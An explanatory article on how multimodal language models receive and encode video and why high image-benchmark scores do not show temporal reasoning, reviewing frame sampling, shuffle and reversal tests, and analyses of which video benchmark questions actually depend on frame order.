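# Measuring video understanding in multimodal language models, and why image scores do not show temporal reasoning

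## What does a model receive when it is given a video?

A multimodal language model takes in pictures, and sometimes sound, along with text, and replies in text. Video understanding means answering questions about a video, describing it, or finding the moment when something happens in it. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of videos and questions with known answers, and publish the percentage that each model gets right. Many of the same models do well on benchmarks made of single images, and people often conclude from this that they understand video. How well image scores support that conclusion depends on what the model receives when someone uploads a video, and on what is needed to answer the questions.

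*Watch, Remember, Reason*, a survey of the field (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), defines a video as a sequence of frames, or still pictures, with sound and subtitles as optional further inputs. An ordinary camera running at 30 frames per second (fps) records 300 frames in ten seconds.

Suppose such a clip shows a cook. The cook cracks an egg into a blue bowl between seconds 1 and 2, then stirs the egg with a fork from second 3 until just after second 7, circling the bowl once per second. At 7.3 seconds the cook waves to someone at the door for 0.4 seconds. At second 8 the cook pours the egg into a hot pan, and at second 9 the pan spits and the cook steps back. A kettle in the background steams from 4.5 seconds to the end.

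### Frame sampling

Most systems take in only some of the 300 frames, which they choose in a step called frame sampling. According to Google's developers' guide to video input, Gemini models sample at 1 fps by default, and fast action may lose detail at that rate. The kitchen clip then becomes ten stills, taken at seconds 0 to 9, and the other 290 frames never reach the model. The wave falls between the stills at 7 and 8 seconds, so no still shows it. The fork goes round the bowl once a second, so it is at the same point in every still, and only blur and the look of the egg distinguish a stirring fork from a resting one.

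If an event lasts *d* seconds and starts at a random moment, and the system samples *r* frames per second, the chance that at least one frame catches the event is *d* × *r*, up to a maximum of 1. For a 0.4-second wave at 1 fps, that chance is 40%, so missing the wave was not unusual. Even a frame that catches the wave shows only a raised hand. Telling which way the hand moved requires at least two frames, and two frames a second apart cannot both fall within the wave.

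Other systems fix the number of frames instead of the rate. Cheng, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *VideoLLaMA 2: Advancing Spatial-Temporal Modeling and Audio Understanding in Video-LLMs*, took 8 frames from each video when they compared designs for their model. Many current systems combine a rate with a frame budget, the largest number of frames the model gets for one video. Alibaba's Qwen Team, in its *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), tested its model on most video benchmarks at 2 fps with a budget of 2,048 frames, enough to cover about 17 minutes at that rate. If 2,048 frames are spread evenly over a two-hour film, they are about three and a half seconds apart.

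### From pictures to tokens

A language model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector, or list of numbers. To handle images, most systems put an image encoder and a connector in front of the language model. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design. The encoder cuts a frame into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. The connector combines every four neighbouring vectors into one of the length that the language model takes, which is 3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. The encoder also treats two consecutive frames as a single unit, which further reduces the number of tokens by half.

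For example, the software library Keras lists settings for a later model, Qwen3.5, that divide each frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels yields 40 × 30 = 1,200 squares. Joining the squares in groups of four leaves 300 tokens, which together represent two frames. At 2 fps, the kitchen clip has twenty frames, or ten pairs, so it takes 3,000 tokens if the software does not shrink the frames first.

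An encoder that processes each frame separately, like the one in VideoLLaMA 2, can capture only the objects, places, text and postures visible in a single frame. One that processes frames in pairs can capture a change between the two frames. In both designs, later stages, mainly the language model, do most of the comparison between moments, which image benchmarks barely test.

Each token adds to the price and computing time, and a model can hold only so many at once. For the current Gemini models, Google's *Media resolution* page lists 70 tokens per video frame at the default setting and 280 at the high one, plus 25 per second of sound. (The video guide lists slightly lower frame figures, 66 and 258.) At the default setting and 1 fps, the kitchen clip therefore takes 700 tokens for its ten frames and 250 for its sound. A single photograph takes 1,120 by default, which is sixteen times as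 many as one frame and more than all ten frames together. So even a question about static content may be harder to answer from a video frame than from a photograph of the same kitchen.

Raising the frame rate recovers the wave, at a price that grows in proportion:

| Frames per second | Stills from the clip | Picture tokens, at 70 a still | Chance that a still catches the wave | Chance that two or more do |
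|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 700 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 20 | 1,400 | 80% | 0% |
| 4 | 40 | 2,800 | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 50 | 3,500 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 300 | 21,000 | 100% | 100% |

Even the token count in the last row is manageable for a ten-second video. An hour of video takes 252,000 picture tokens at 1 fps and more than 7.5 million at 30 fps, while the Gemini models that Google describes as suited to long videos can take in one million. Developers can also include more frames by making each one less sharp. The Qwen Team capped the tokens for a whole video at 224,000, which leaves about 110 per frame when a video uses the maximum of 2,048 frames.

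### Marking the time

The language model now has a long row of vectors and also needs information about their order. One solution is positional encoding, which uses numbers to mark where each piece of input stands in the sequence. In the Qwen models, each picture token carries three such numbers, for time, height and width. In Qwen2-VL, released in 2024, the time number counted frames, so ten frames from ten seconds of video had the same time numbers as ten frames from ten minutes. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* describes tying the time number to real seconds, so that a wider gap between numbers means more time passed between frames.

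The Qwen Team dropped that scheme in the next version, Qwen3-VL, because the position numbers grew very large and sparse over a long video, and because the model could learn the scheme only if its training videos covered many different frame rates. Qwen3-VL instead receives the time as text before each group of frames, in a form such as "3.0 seconds". *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how models locate events in video, did the same, with times to a tenth of a second. The written times take up some tokens, but they also survive compression, as *VidToC* (2026) points out. When a system discards tokens to save space, its designers must decide whether the remaining tokens keep their old position numbers, with gaps, or get new ones, but the written times are the same either way.

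A model can thus get information about time from what the pictures show, from written timestamps and from position numbers. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, found two models that had similar scores but relied on different sources, so a right answer about order does not by itself prove that the model worked out the order from the pictures.

The question comes after the video tokens. The language model then generates its answer one token at a time, basing each token on the video tokens, the question and the tokens it has already generated.

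### Models that get no video, and models that pick their own frames

Some leading models do not accept video. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text and images as inputs and marks video as not supported, and the news item *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the same two inputs for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. To test such a model on video, a tester has to cut the clip into stills and send those, so the result can depend on which stills the tester chooses. Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to many models, recommends this method for image-only models and notes that the stills preserve neither sound nor motion.

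In other systems, the model chooses what to load. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, announced a mode in which the model looks through the video in steps and decides which moments to load, at what frame rate, and whether as pictures, sound or transcript. It could in principle go back to the gap between seconds 7 and 8 and find the wave. They report that the mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens and improves accuracy by up to 7%. The fixed rate remains the default, but the new mode complicates measurement because the model may now look at different frames for two questions about the same video.

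### How answers become a score

Most video benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark by comparing letters. The score is the share of right answers, and it means little without the chance level, which is the average score from blind guessing. The chance level is 50% with two options, 25% with four and 12.5% with eight. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, the share it knows is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is its accuracy and *c* is the chance level. An accuracy of 60% then corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers with two options, 47% with four and 54% with eight.

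Real benchmarks often mix question formats. Rahman notes that questions in TempCompass, a benchmark of 410 videos and 1,580 questions about time, have two to four options depending on the kind of question. In TVBench, another benchmark built to test understanding of time, the average chance level is 31.5%. Models can also score well above chance without seeing any frames, by using clues in a question's wording or ruling out an implausible option.

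Open questions, where the model writes its own answer, prevent most lucky guesses because there are no options to choose from, but they are harder to mark. If the reference answer is "because the pan spat" and the model writes "hot fat jumped out at him", a program that matches words will mark it wrong. Testers therefore often use a second language model to judge the answer against the reference. The Qwen Team did this for one benchmark, VideoMMMU, because marking by fixed rules had proved too inaccurate. The grading model also makes mistakes, and replacing it can change the score even if the model under test stays the same.

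In a third format, the model gives the start and end times of an event. The score is the overlap between the model's interval and the correct one, divided by the total time the two cover. If the correct answer is seconds 4 to 6 and the model gives 5 to 7, the intervals overlap for one second and together cover three, so the score is 0.33.

### What a question can demand

Two questions about the same video can require very different things of a model. Each of these concerns the kitchen clip:

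| Kind | Question | What the answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Static content | What colour is the bowl? | Any one frame that shows it |
| Order | Does the kettle start to steam before or after the cook cracks the egg? | Two moments, in the right sequence |
| Direction | Does the fork go round clockwise or anticlockwise? | Several frames within one turn |
| Speed | Does the clip run at normal speed or in slow motion? | How far things move in a known time |
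| Duration and overlap | For about how long does the kettle steam while the cook is stirring? | The start and end of two events |
| Cause | Why does the cook step back? | Two events and a link between them |
| Procedure | The recipe says: crack the egg, salt it, stir it, pour it into the pan. Which step is missing? | Every step, checked against the recipe |

All but the first require temporal reasoning, that is, answering from what changes across frames, but not all in the same way. In Rahman's tests on TempCompass, two families of open models lost 11 percentage points on speed questions when given a single frame instead of the video. When given all the frames in random order, one family lost only 5 points and the other only 1. At least as they are phrased in TempCompass, speed questions require several frames but depend little on their order.

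Sampling also limits what even a perfect reasoner could answer. The fork question can't be answered at 1 fps or even at 2 fps, where the fork alternates between two opposite points and could have travelled either way round. For the overlap question, stills one second apart show only that the kettle began to steam between seconds 4 and 5 and that the stirring stopped between seconds 7 and 8. The overlap, which is actually about two and a half seconds, could therefore be anything from two to four.

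The wording of a question matters as much. The answer to the order question in the table is hard to guess. If the question had asked whether the cook stirred the egg before or after pouring it into the pan, a language model or anyone who has made an omelette could have answered without the video. The question about cause has a similar weakness, because people usually step back from a stove for the same reason, which makes the answer easy to guess.

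Procedural understanding, the ability to follow an activity made of steps, draws on most of the other kinds at once. The recipe question is also difficult because no frame shows a missing step. Adding a pinch of salt takes perhaps half a second, so at 1 fps the model can receive the same ten frames whether the cook salted the egg between two of them or forgot the salt.

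## Why does a high image score not show reasoning about time?

MMMU-Pro is a widely used test of how well models understand still images. Its college-level questions cover 30 subjects and use charts, diagrams, maps, chemical structures and other pictures. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made it from an older benchmark, MMMU. They gave four language models the old questions without the pictures, ten times each, and removed any question that at least three of the models usually got right. They then raised the number of options from four to ten, which cut the score expected from guessing to about 13%. They also had people photograph or screenshot each question, so that in half of the test the model must read the question from the image as well. The benchmark has 1,730 questions in each of the two formats.

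In 2024, GPT-4o answered 54% of the ten-option questions correctly and 50% of the photographed ones. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, an independent testing firm's results page, now lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. These scores are above the 73% to 85% that Yue and colleagues expected of human experts, although they estimated this range from people's results on the old MMMU and nobody took the new test. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), another testing firm's ranking, uses an easier four-option format. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the ranking with 90.6%, and Claude Opus 5, which does not accept video, is second with 89.9%.

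Some image questions involve a sequence. One in the original MMMU uses a figure showing the five stages of infection by a bacteriophage, a virus that attacks bacteria. Llama-3-70B, a language model that takes only text, chose the right order without the figure, using general knowledge of how such infections usually proceed. Such knowledge is useful, but it differs from the ability to work out the order of events in a particular video.

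### The order-blind model

Imagine a model that knows which frames it has received but not their order. The following argument shows how such a model would do on images and on video:

1. Let a clip be the frames (*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) and its reversal the same frames as (*x*ₙ, …, *x*₂, *x*₁). A model is order-blind if its answer depends only on the question and on which frames it gets.
2. A photograph is a single frame, which has only one possible order. Order-blindness therefore costs nothing on images, and an order-blind model can score 100% on any image benchmark.
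3. A clip and its reversal contain the same frames, so an order-blind model gives the same answer to both.
4. If the right answer differs between the two, as it does for "Is this video playing forward or backward?", the model gets exactly one of them right. Over any number of such pairs it scores 50%, and it never gets a whole pair right.

If the model answers randomly, saying "forward" with probability *p* each time, its average accuracy is still 50%, and it gets both videos right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

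When the kitchen clip is played backwards, an egg rises from the pan into the bowl and then returns to its shell. A model that ignores the order of frames can identify the colour of the bowl in both versions but can't distinguish the forward version from the reversed one.

A system can also be sensitive to the order of frames without having image skill. A simple program that tracks whether the brightest patch in a video moves up or down could distinguish a falling lamp from a rising one without recognising a lamp, but it would fail every question in MMMU-Pro. Image skill and sensitivity to order are therefore logically independent. Only experiments can show whether they are correlated in practice, as they may be.

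### Real models on clips and their reversals

A clip and its reversal are the simplest minimal pair, meaning two videos with the same static content but different right answers. Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell if each video was playing forward or backward in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*. They used 212 three-second clips of events whose direction people can easily see, such as falls, explosions and cutting. The clips came from an earlier experiment in which ten people had judged every clip in both directions. People got 89.2% of the resulting 424 videos right. Most models scored near 50%, and Qwen2-VL-7B scored exactly 50% because it answered "forward" every time.

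That pattern is consistent with Qwen2-VL-7B being order-blind but doesn't prove it, since a model could detect the order and still be strongly biased toward answering "forward". People have a weaker version of this bias. In the original experiment, which also included more ambiguous clips, they misjudged 39% of reversed clips and 9% of forward ones.

Models that score higher on images can still do poorly on direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on direction, 59.9%, and GPT-4o got 52.6%. On images, Vals AI lists an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 81.3% and GPT-4o at 62.2%. After correcting for guessing, Gemini scores about 75% on images and 20% on direction, and GPT-4o about 50% and 5%. The lower frame rate may explain part of the shortfall, because these models received four frames per second while people watched about thirty. Both models are also from an older generation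 than the current leaders on MMMU-Pro.

Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, looked for the stage at which models lose information about frame order. They trained a small classifier to judge a video's direction from an encoder's output alone, and tested it on the same 424 videos. The classifier scored 50.0% with DINOv2, an image encoder, and between 81% and 89% with three encoders designed to compare frames. With one of these three, InternVideo2, the score fell from 81.1% to 49.5% after the encoder was trained further to match its output to text.

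The DINOv2 result follows from the argument above. DINOv2 encodes each frame separately, and the classifier, as Han and colleagues describe it, combines the frames without marking their positions, so the two together cannot detect frame order. A complete model also has position numbers and could in principle do better with the same frames. But Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which have such numbers, stayed between 49% and 50% even after Han and colleagues trained them on clips labelled by direction. A model that Han and colleagues built around a video encoder and trained for this task scored 98.1%, which shows that a different design can do it.

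### Static and temporal questions in the same test

Image and video benchmarks differ in many ways, including subject matter, picture quality and question format, so comparing their scores does not isolate reasoning about time. Pourreza, Dagli and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?*, reduced this problem by putting static and temporal questions into one test. They hired people to film themselves with a phone or laptop while asking a question aloud, such as "How many times did I clap?" The dataset has 2,900 clips, averaging five seconds, with one question each. Annotators wrote down the question, the right answer and the earliest moment at which a viewer could answer.

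For the comparison below, the models received the written question and the clip up to that moment. They answered in their own words, and a language model, Qwen3-8B, marked the answers. Pourreza and colleagues counted six categories of question as static and six as temporal, and left out subjective questions such as "Does this outfit look good?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Category | Clips | Human | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VideoLLaMA3-7B |
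|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All static** | 1,867 | 88 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 58 | 62 |
| Object attributes | 562 | 78 | 72 | 70 | 77 | 65 | 71 |
| Object counting | 286 | 97 | 72 | 67 | 63 | 55 | 51 |
| Object detection | 211 | 95 | 69 | 71 | 62 | 51 | 66 |
| Object referencing | 706 | 90 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 55 | 60 |
| Object understanding | 79 | 100 | 65 | 59 | 68 | 57 | 54 |
| Reading text | 23 | 100 | 70 | 78 | 74 | 61 | 48 |
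| **All temporal** | 990 | 86 | 46 | 44 | 46 | 37 | 45 |
| Action attributes | 155 | 83 | 51 | 55 | 51 | 46 | 47 |
| Action counting | 225 | 86 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 33 |
| Action detection | 440 | 89 | 60 | 50 | 53 | 43 | 48 |
| Action understanding | 110 | 86 | 59 | 50 | 63 | 48 | 47 |
| Scene understanding | 38 | 75 | 79 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Sound with picture | 22 | 100 | 4 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 35 |

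Humans score 88.4% on static questions and 86.5% on temporal ones, a drop of about 2 points. Four of the models drop by 19 to 22 points, and VideoLLaMA3 drops by 17.

Much of that loss comes from counting actions. Without that category, the gap shrinks to about 8 points for GPT-4o and 13 to 15 for the others. Counting was particularly hard for GPT-4o because Pourreza and colleagues gave it only four frames per clip, at half size, which is too few for anyone to count claps reliably. Counting also has little to do with the direction of time, since a video of four claps still shows four claps when played backwards.

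The categories are also loose. One frame is enough to answer some of the questions counted as temporal, such as "What room am I in?" or, if the gesture is a raised thumb, "What does this gesture mean?" Questions about sound also count as temporal, but GPT-4o received no sound. Some of these choices widen the gap and others narrow it.

The human figure comes from one person who answered 300 questions, about 96 of them temporal, judging by the percentages. With so few temporal questions, the true human difference could be anywhere from a 10-point loss to a 6-point gain. A 10-point loss would still be much smaller than the models' losses over all categories, but not much smaller than the gaps that remain without action counting. Marking errors matter less for the comparison, unless they affect one kind of question more than the other. In a sample of 300 GPT-4o answers, human raters accepted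 64% and Qwen3-8B accepted 59%.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models did worse on questions about actions than about objects. It is weaker evidence about frame order, because Pourreza and colleagues did not compare the static and temporal scores with the frames shuffled.

### Single-frame models in 2022

Earlier research had shown that a model could do well on video benchmarks using static content alone. Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, trained a model called Singularity on one randomly chosen frame from each video. During testing it received several frames, but no information about their order. One task was retrieval, which means finding the video that matches a description. On DiDeMo, a collection of Flickr videos, Singularity ranked the right video first 47.4% of the time, compared with 42.8% for CLIP4Clip,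 which was trained on 64 frames per video and pretrained on far more data. With more training data, Singularity also scored 43.1% on the question-answering benchmark ActivityNet-QA, compared with 41.4% for the best earlier model in the comparison.

Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, introduced the atemporal probe, a small model that takes a few shuffled frames from a video, selects one, and passes on only that frame to answer the question. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to process each frame. On MSR-VTT-MC, where the task is to choose the right caption out of five, the probe scored 93.2% and the best video model scored 92.1%. On How2QA, a benchmark of instructional videos, the probe scored 65.1% and the best video model scored 60.9%.

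Video models had little advantage even on NExT-QA, which was designed to test causal and temporal understanding. The probe scored 49.2% overall and a comparable video model scored 50.4%, where chance is 20%. The probe scored slightly higher than the video model on causal questions (48.3% to 46.8%) and lower on temporal questions (46.7% to 52.1%). In one example, a single frame of a child on a cycle was enough to answer a question about how something happened. Buch and colleagues also found that one well-chosen frame was often enough to answer questions about the number of objects, because it showed all of them together. The probe has an advantage over a model that gets a random frame, since it can search for the most useful one. CLIP with a single frame and no search scored 43.7% on NExT-QA.

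Because a model without access to frame order could match the best video models on these datasets, a high score on them is no evidence of temporal reasoning. The video models of the time may still have been capable of it. Lei and colleagues built a new retrieval task on which comparing frames helped much more. It used Something-Something, a dataset of short clips of people handling objects, with descriptions that left out the objects, as in "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it". Singularity ranked a correct video first for only 42.0% of descriptions, while a version with four frames and a small added component for comparing them reached 77.0%. On DiDeMo, the same addition had raised the score by less than 2 points.

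Buch and colleagues used their probe to select harder questions from NExT-QA. On this subset, the probe fell to 20.2%, about chance, while a video model scored 44.1%. The gap is partly due to the method, because they chose the questions using the probe's failures. Researchers have since applied similar checks to current video benchmarks.

### What carries over from images to video

Image training does help models with video, and sometimes with order. Lydakis, Hermans and colleagues (2025), in *How Important are Videos for Training Video LLMs?*, studied two versions of LongVU, an open video model whose makers had also released checkpoints from before its video training. These early checkpoints had learned only from text and images, and did not answer multiple-choice questions about video in the required format. Lydakis and colleagues fixed this with a single training step on artificial videos,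 which they made by stringing photographs together. They then tested the models on TVBench, with the frames in order and shuffled. The difference between the two scores is the order-gain:

| Language model in LongVU | Training | Frames in order | Frames shuffled | Order-gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Text and images | 45.6% | 38.8% | 6.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Also video | 51.2% | 38.8% | 12.4 points |
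| Qwen2 (7B) | Text and images | 50.5% | 40.0% | 10.5 points |
| Qwen2 (7B) | Also video | 55.8% | 39.7% | 16.1 points |

All four scores with the frames in order were well above the chance level of about a third. The models without video training clearly used frame order. Showing them the frames in order instead of shuffled raised their scores by more than half as much as it did for the video-trained versions. Shuffled scores were nearly the same with and without video training, so almost all of the improvement from video training depended on order.

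The transfer was uneven. The image-trained Llama version scored 77.6% on questions about which direction an object moves, slightly more than the video-trained one. These questions use computer-generated clips of simple shapes, and the training images included pictures that look much like them. But on questions that require telling an action from its opposite, where chance is 50%, the image-trained models scored only 55.0% and 58.1%. Lydakis and colleagues leave open how the models answer any of these questions correctly. A plausible explanation is that the image training lets the model recognise what is in each frame, the position numbers indicate which frame came first, and the language model applies what it learned about sequences from text.

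The order-blind model is thus hypothetical, and most real models have the means to do better. But a model also needs to have learned to use the information it receives about position. Qwen2-VL-7B has position numbers too, and its answers about direction were still no better than chance.

Many temporal tasks also require recognition. To say whether the kettle steamed before the egg cracked, a model has to recognise a kettle, steam and an egg. Lei and colleagues' results separate the contribution of recognition from that of reasoning about time. When they added about 12 million images to the training data of their four-frame model, its score on Something-Something descriptions that name the objects rose from 44.1% to 47.4%. Its score on descriptions that don't name them rose only from 77.0% to 77.6%.

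A still image can also imply motion. A person in mid-air has jumped or fallen, and a cook leaning away from a spitting pan has probably just stepped back. This may be why Singularity, which had no information about order, found a correct video for 42% of the descriptions without objects, when a random pick would succeed less than 1% of the time. Guessing motion from a still works well on ordinary footage because events usually unfold in familiar ways. It fails when the same still could belong to two different events, such as a ball rising and a ball falling.

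### What an image score is evidence for

A high score on MMMU-Pro is good evidence that a model can recognise what is in a picture, read text and diagrams, and combine this information with knowledge of a subject. It also makes some explanations of failure on video less likely. If a model that scores 89% on MMMU-Pro gets the order of events in the kitchen wrong, it probably did not misidentify the kettle, unless the frames lacked detail.

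A low image score is more informative about video understanding than a high one. A model that cannot recognise objects will fail most questions about what happened to them, but being able to recognise them does not guarantee that it can follow how they change. Image scores are also now too close together to separate the leading models. The top fifteen in Vals AI's ranking are within about 3 points, and Vals AI reports a standard deviation of about 1 point for a score.

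Finding out whether better image models tend to be better at temporal questions requires measuring many models, and the five that Pourreza and colleagues compared provide only weak evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored lowest on both static and temporal questions. The other four scored 62% to 67% on static questions and 44% to 46% on temporal ones. Among those four, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest static score but the lowest temporal score.

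## How much of a video benchmark score depends on frames and their order?

Researchers can find out what a video score depends on by taking away part of the input and asking the same questions again. A text-only test takes away the video, a single-frame test leaves one picture, and a shuffle test keeps all the pictures but puts them in random order. Rahman ran versions of all three on TempCompass, the benchmark of short videos with questions about time. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, got these results:

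| What the model received | Correct answers | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Blank frames | 40.6% | |
| The opening frame, repeated | 51.8% | +11.2 points |
| All frames, shuffled | 57.9% | +6.1 points |
| All frames, in order | 74.3% | +16.4 points |

The model kept more than half of its score when it was given no visual input. Part of that remaining score comes from lucky guesses, and part probably comes from clues in the wording. Accuracy was 22.5 points higher with the full video than with a single frame, a difference called the multi-frame gain. The order gain was 16.4 points.

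Each gain depends on both the model and the questions. A large order-gain means that the questions depend on frame order and the model can make some use of it. An order-gain of zero could mean that the questions don't depend on order, or that the model can't use it.

The opening frame often shows which of two events came first. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 55.6% of TempCompass's order questions correctly from the opening frame alone, but only 49.0% when it was given all the frames in shuffled order.

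Written timestamps make an even bigger difference. In the shuffle test above, Qwen3-VL received the frames in a new order but the timestamps in their original order, so a frame from the end of the video could be labeled with a time from the beginning. When Rahman moved the timestamps with their frames, the score on shuffled frames rose from 57.9% to 65.1%, and the order-gain fell from 16.4 points to 9.2. The model presumably used the timestamps to work out the original order. A published order-gain is hard to interpret unless the testers also report how they handled the timestamps.

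### MVBench and its critics

Early measures of this kind came from TOMATO, a 2024 benchmark. The same year, TVBench criticised MVBench, a popular collection of video tasks, because models could answer many of its questions from the text or a single frame, and shuffling the frames made little difference to their scores.

In *TIME*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found similar weaknesses in MVBench and TempCompass. VideoLLaMA 2 scored above chance on both benchmarks when all the frames were black, and clearly higher with one real frame.

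TVBench scores depend much more on the video. Rahman tested Molmo2-4B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the benchmark. Random guessing would score 31.5%. The model scored 35.5% with a single frame, 38.5% with the frames shuffled and 66.2% with the frames in order.

To build their benchmark, TIMEBench, Wang and colleagues had three open models answer every question from one random frame, then removed the questions that at least two models got right. Some of these removals are due to chance, since three models guessing blindly would eliminate about 16% of four-option questions. On the remaining questions, VideoLLaMA 2 scored below chance with black frames, with a single frame, and even with the whole video (27.4%, compared with 28.3% for random answers). Its low scores with less input therefore don't prove that the questions require temporal reasoning, because the questions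 were too hard for this model in every condition.

### Sorting the questions of seven benchmarks

A shuffle test on a whole benchmark gives an average but doesn't identify the questions that depend on order. In *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, Feng, Lai and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried to identify them with a procedure called VBenchComp. They first confirmed that many benchmark questions can be answered without the video or with its frames out of order. GPT-4o answered up to 50% of the questions in Video-MME and NExT-QA correctly without seeing the videos, while random guessing would get 25% and 20% respectively. Shuffling the frames barely changed the scores of several models, large and small. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher on EgoSchema with the frames shuffled, as did GPT-4o on NExT-QA.

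VBenchComp uses the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to put each question into one of four groups:

1. If both models answer correctly without the video, the question is answerable from text.
2. Otherwise, the models get the frames in order and then in two random orders. If both are right every time, the question is "semantic", meaning that static content is enough.
3. If either model is right with the frames in order but wrong after shuffling, the question is temporal.
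4. All remaining questions are "others". Some are too hard for both models, and some may require sound.

The table shows the percentage of questions in each group:

| Benchmark | Questions | Answerable from text | Semantic | Temporal | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 1,337 | 27.2 | 23.0 | 17.6 | 32.2 |
| EgoSchema | 500 | 26.6 | 36.4 | 9.0 | 28.0 |
| NExT-QA | 4,996 | 34.8 | 37.6 | 8.7 | 18.8 |
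| Video-MME | 2,700 | 31.1 | 30.0 | 13.7 | 25.1 |
| MLVU | 2,174 | 28.6 | 29.6 | 17.6 | 24.2 |
| LVBench | 1,549 | 9.0 | 20.7 | 22.9 | 47.3 |
| PerceptionTest | 19,140 | 19.0 | 32.8 | 16.3 | 31.9 |

Temporal questions are a minority everywhere, from about 9% of NExT-QA, despite its focus on cause and time, to 23% of LVBench.

### Where a Video-MME score comes from

Feng and colleagues also report how well six open models did on each group. Multiplying a model's accuracy on a group by the group's share of the benchmark gives the number of points that the group adds to the total. For Qwen2-VL-7B on Video-MME, the calculation is:

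| Group | Share of questions | Accuracy | Points added (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from text | 31.15% | 77.8% | 24.2 |
| Semantic | 30.00% | 78.4% | 23.5 |
| Temporal | 13.74% | 36.7% | 5.0 |
| Others | 25.11% | 31.1% | 7.8 |
| Total | 100% | 60.6% | 60.6 |

Temporal questions supply about 5 of the model's 60.6 points. Blind guessing on those questions would still earn 3.4 points, so if the model guessed on all of them and did equally well on the rest, it would score 59.0%, which would look almost the same on a leaderboard.

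A higher total score does not necessarily come from better temporal reasoning. Qwen2-VL-72B scores 68.2%, 7.6 points more than the 7B version, but temporal questions account for just 1.8 points of that improvement. Questions answerable from text account for 2.8 points, semantic questions for 2.4, and other questions for 0.7.

Feng and colleagues point out that a model can score higher overall while doing worse on temporal questions. On EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL-7B beats LLaVA-Video-7B by 65.8% to 61.8% overall, a lead that comes mostly from questions answerable from text. It loses by 37.8% to 46.7% on temporal questions, but EgoSchema has only 45 of these, so the models got 17 and 21 right, a difference too small to rank them.

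Feng and colleagues recommend scoring models only on semantic and temporal questions, which removes nearly half of all questions and leaves the ranking of models much the same. This saves computing time, since running Qwen2-VL-72B on all seven benchmarks took 492 hours on an A100 chip. But the shorter test is still mainly about static content. On Video-MME, 810 of the 1,181 remaining questions are semantic.

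### How far to trust the labels

The labels depend on two models from 2024. A question that depends on order but was too hard for both models would end up among the others, so the temporal group may lack some of the hardest questions. A newer model might also answer more questions from the text alone.

Luck can have the opposite effect and put questions into the temporal group that have nothing to do with time. Suppose that both models guess blindly on a four-option question, with a new guess each time, and that there is only one shuffle:

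1. Both models are right without the video with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The other 15/16 of questions go on to the next step.
2. A given model is right with the frames in order and wrong after the shuffle with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.
3. At least one of the two models does this with probability 1 − (13/16)², or 34%.
4. The procedure therefore labels 15/16 × 34% of the questions as temporal, which is about 32%.

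Feng and colleagues do not specify whether, with two shuffles, a model must fail after one or both for a question to count as temporal. The guessers produce 39% temporal questions if one failure is enough and 25% if both are required.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer some questions reliably, but most of these went into the first two groups, so results on the rest are more likely to reflect luck. On Video-MME, 1,049 questions fall outside those two groups, and 371 of them (35%) are labelled temporal. Random guessing would have given that label to between 26% and 41% of them. On the other six benchmarks, the temporal share is between 24% and 42%, although the number of answer options varies. The size of the temporal group is therefore no evidence that its questions depend on order.

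The labels do carry some information, because other models find temporal questions easier than those in the last group. On Video-MME, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 49.6% on the temporal questions and 33.8% on those in the last group. But this gap would appear even if frame order were irrelevant, because a question was labelled temporal only if GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro had answered it correctly. A better check would be to shuffle the frames for the temporal questions and see whether scores fall for models that weren't used to sort the questions.

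### Playing the video backwards

Luck matters less when testers compare averages over a whole benchmark, because lucky and unlucky changes tend to cancel out. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) made this comparison on eight benchmarks, both with shuffled frames and with reversed video. They also introduced a finer measure, the temporal divergence score, which can detect a drop in a model's confidence even when its answer stays the same.

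To calculate the score, they took the probability a model gives to each answer option when the video plays forward (*p*) and when it plays backward (*q*). The score for a question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ), summed over the options *k*.

Suppose a question about the kitchen clip has two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 90% when the clip plays forward. If that probability falls to 10% when the clip plays backward, the score is 1.76. If it falls only to 80%, the score is 0.04.

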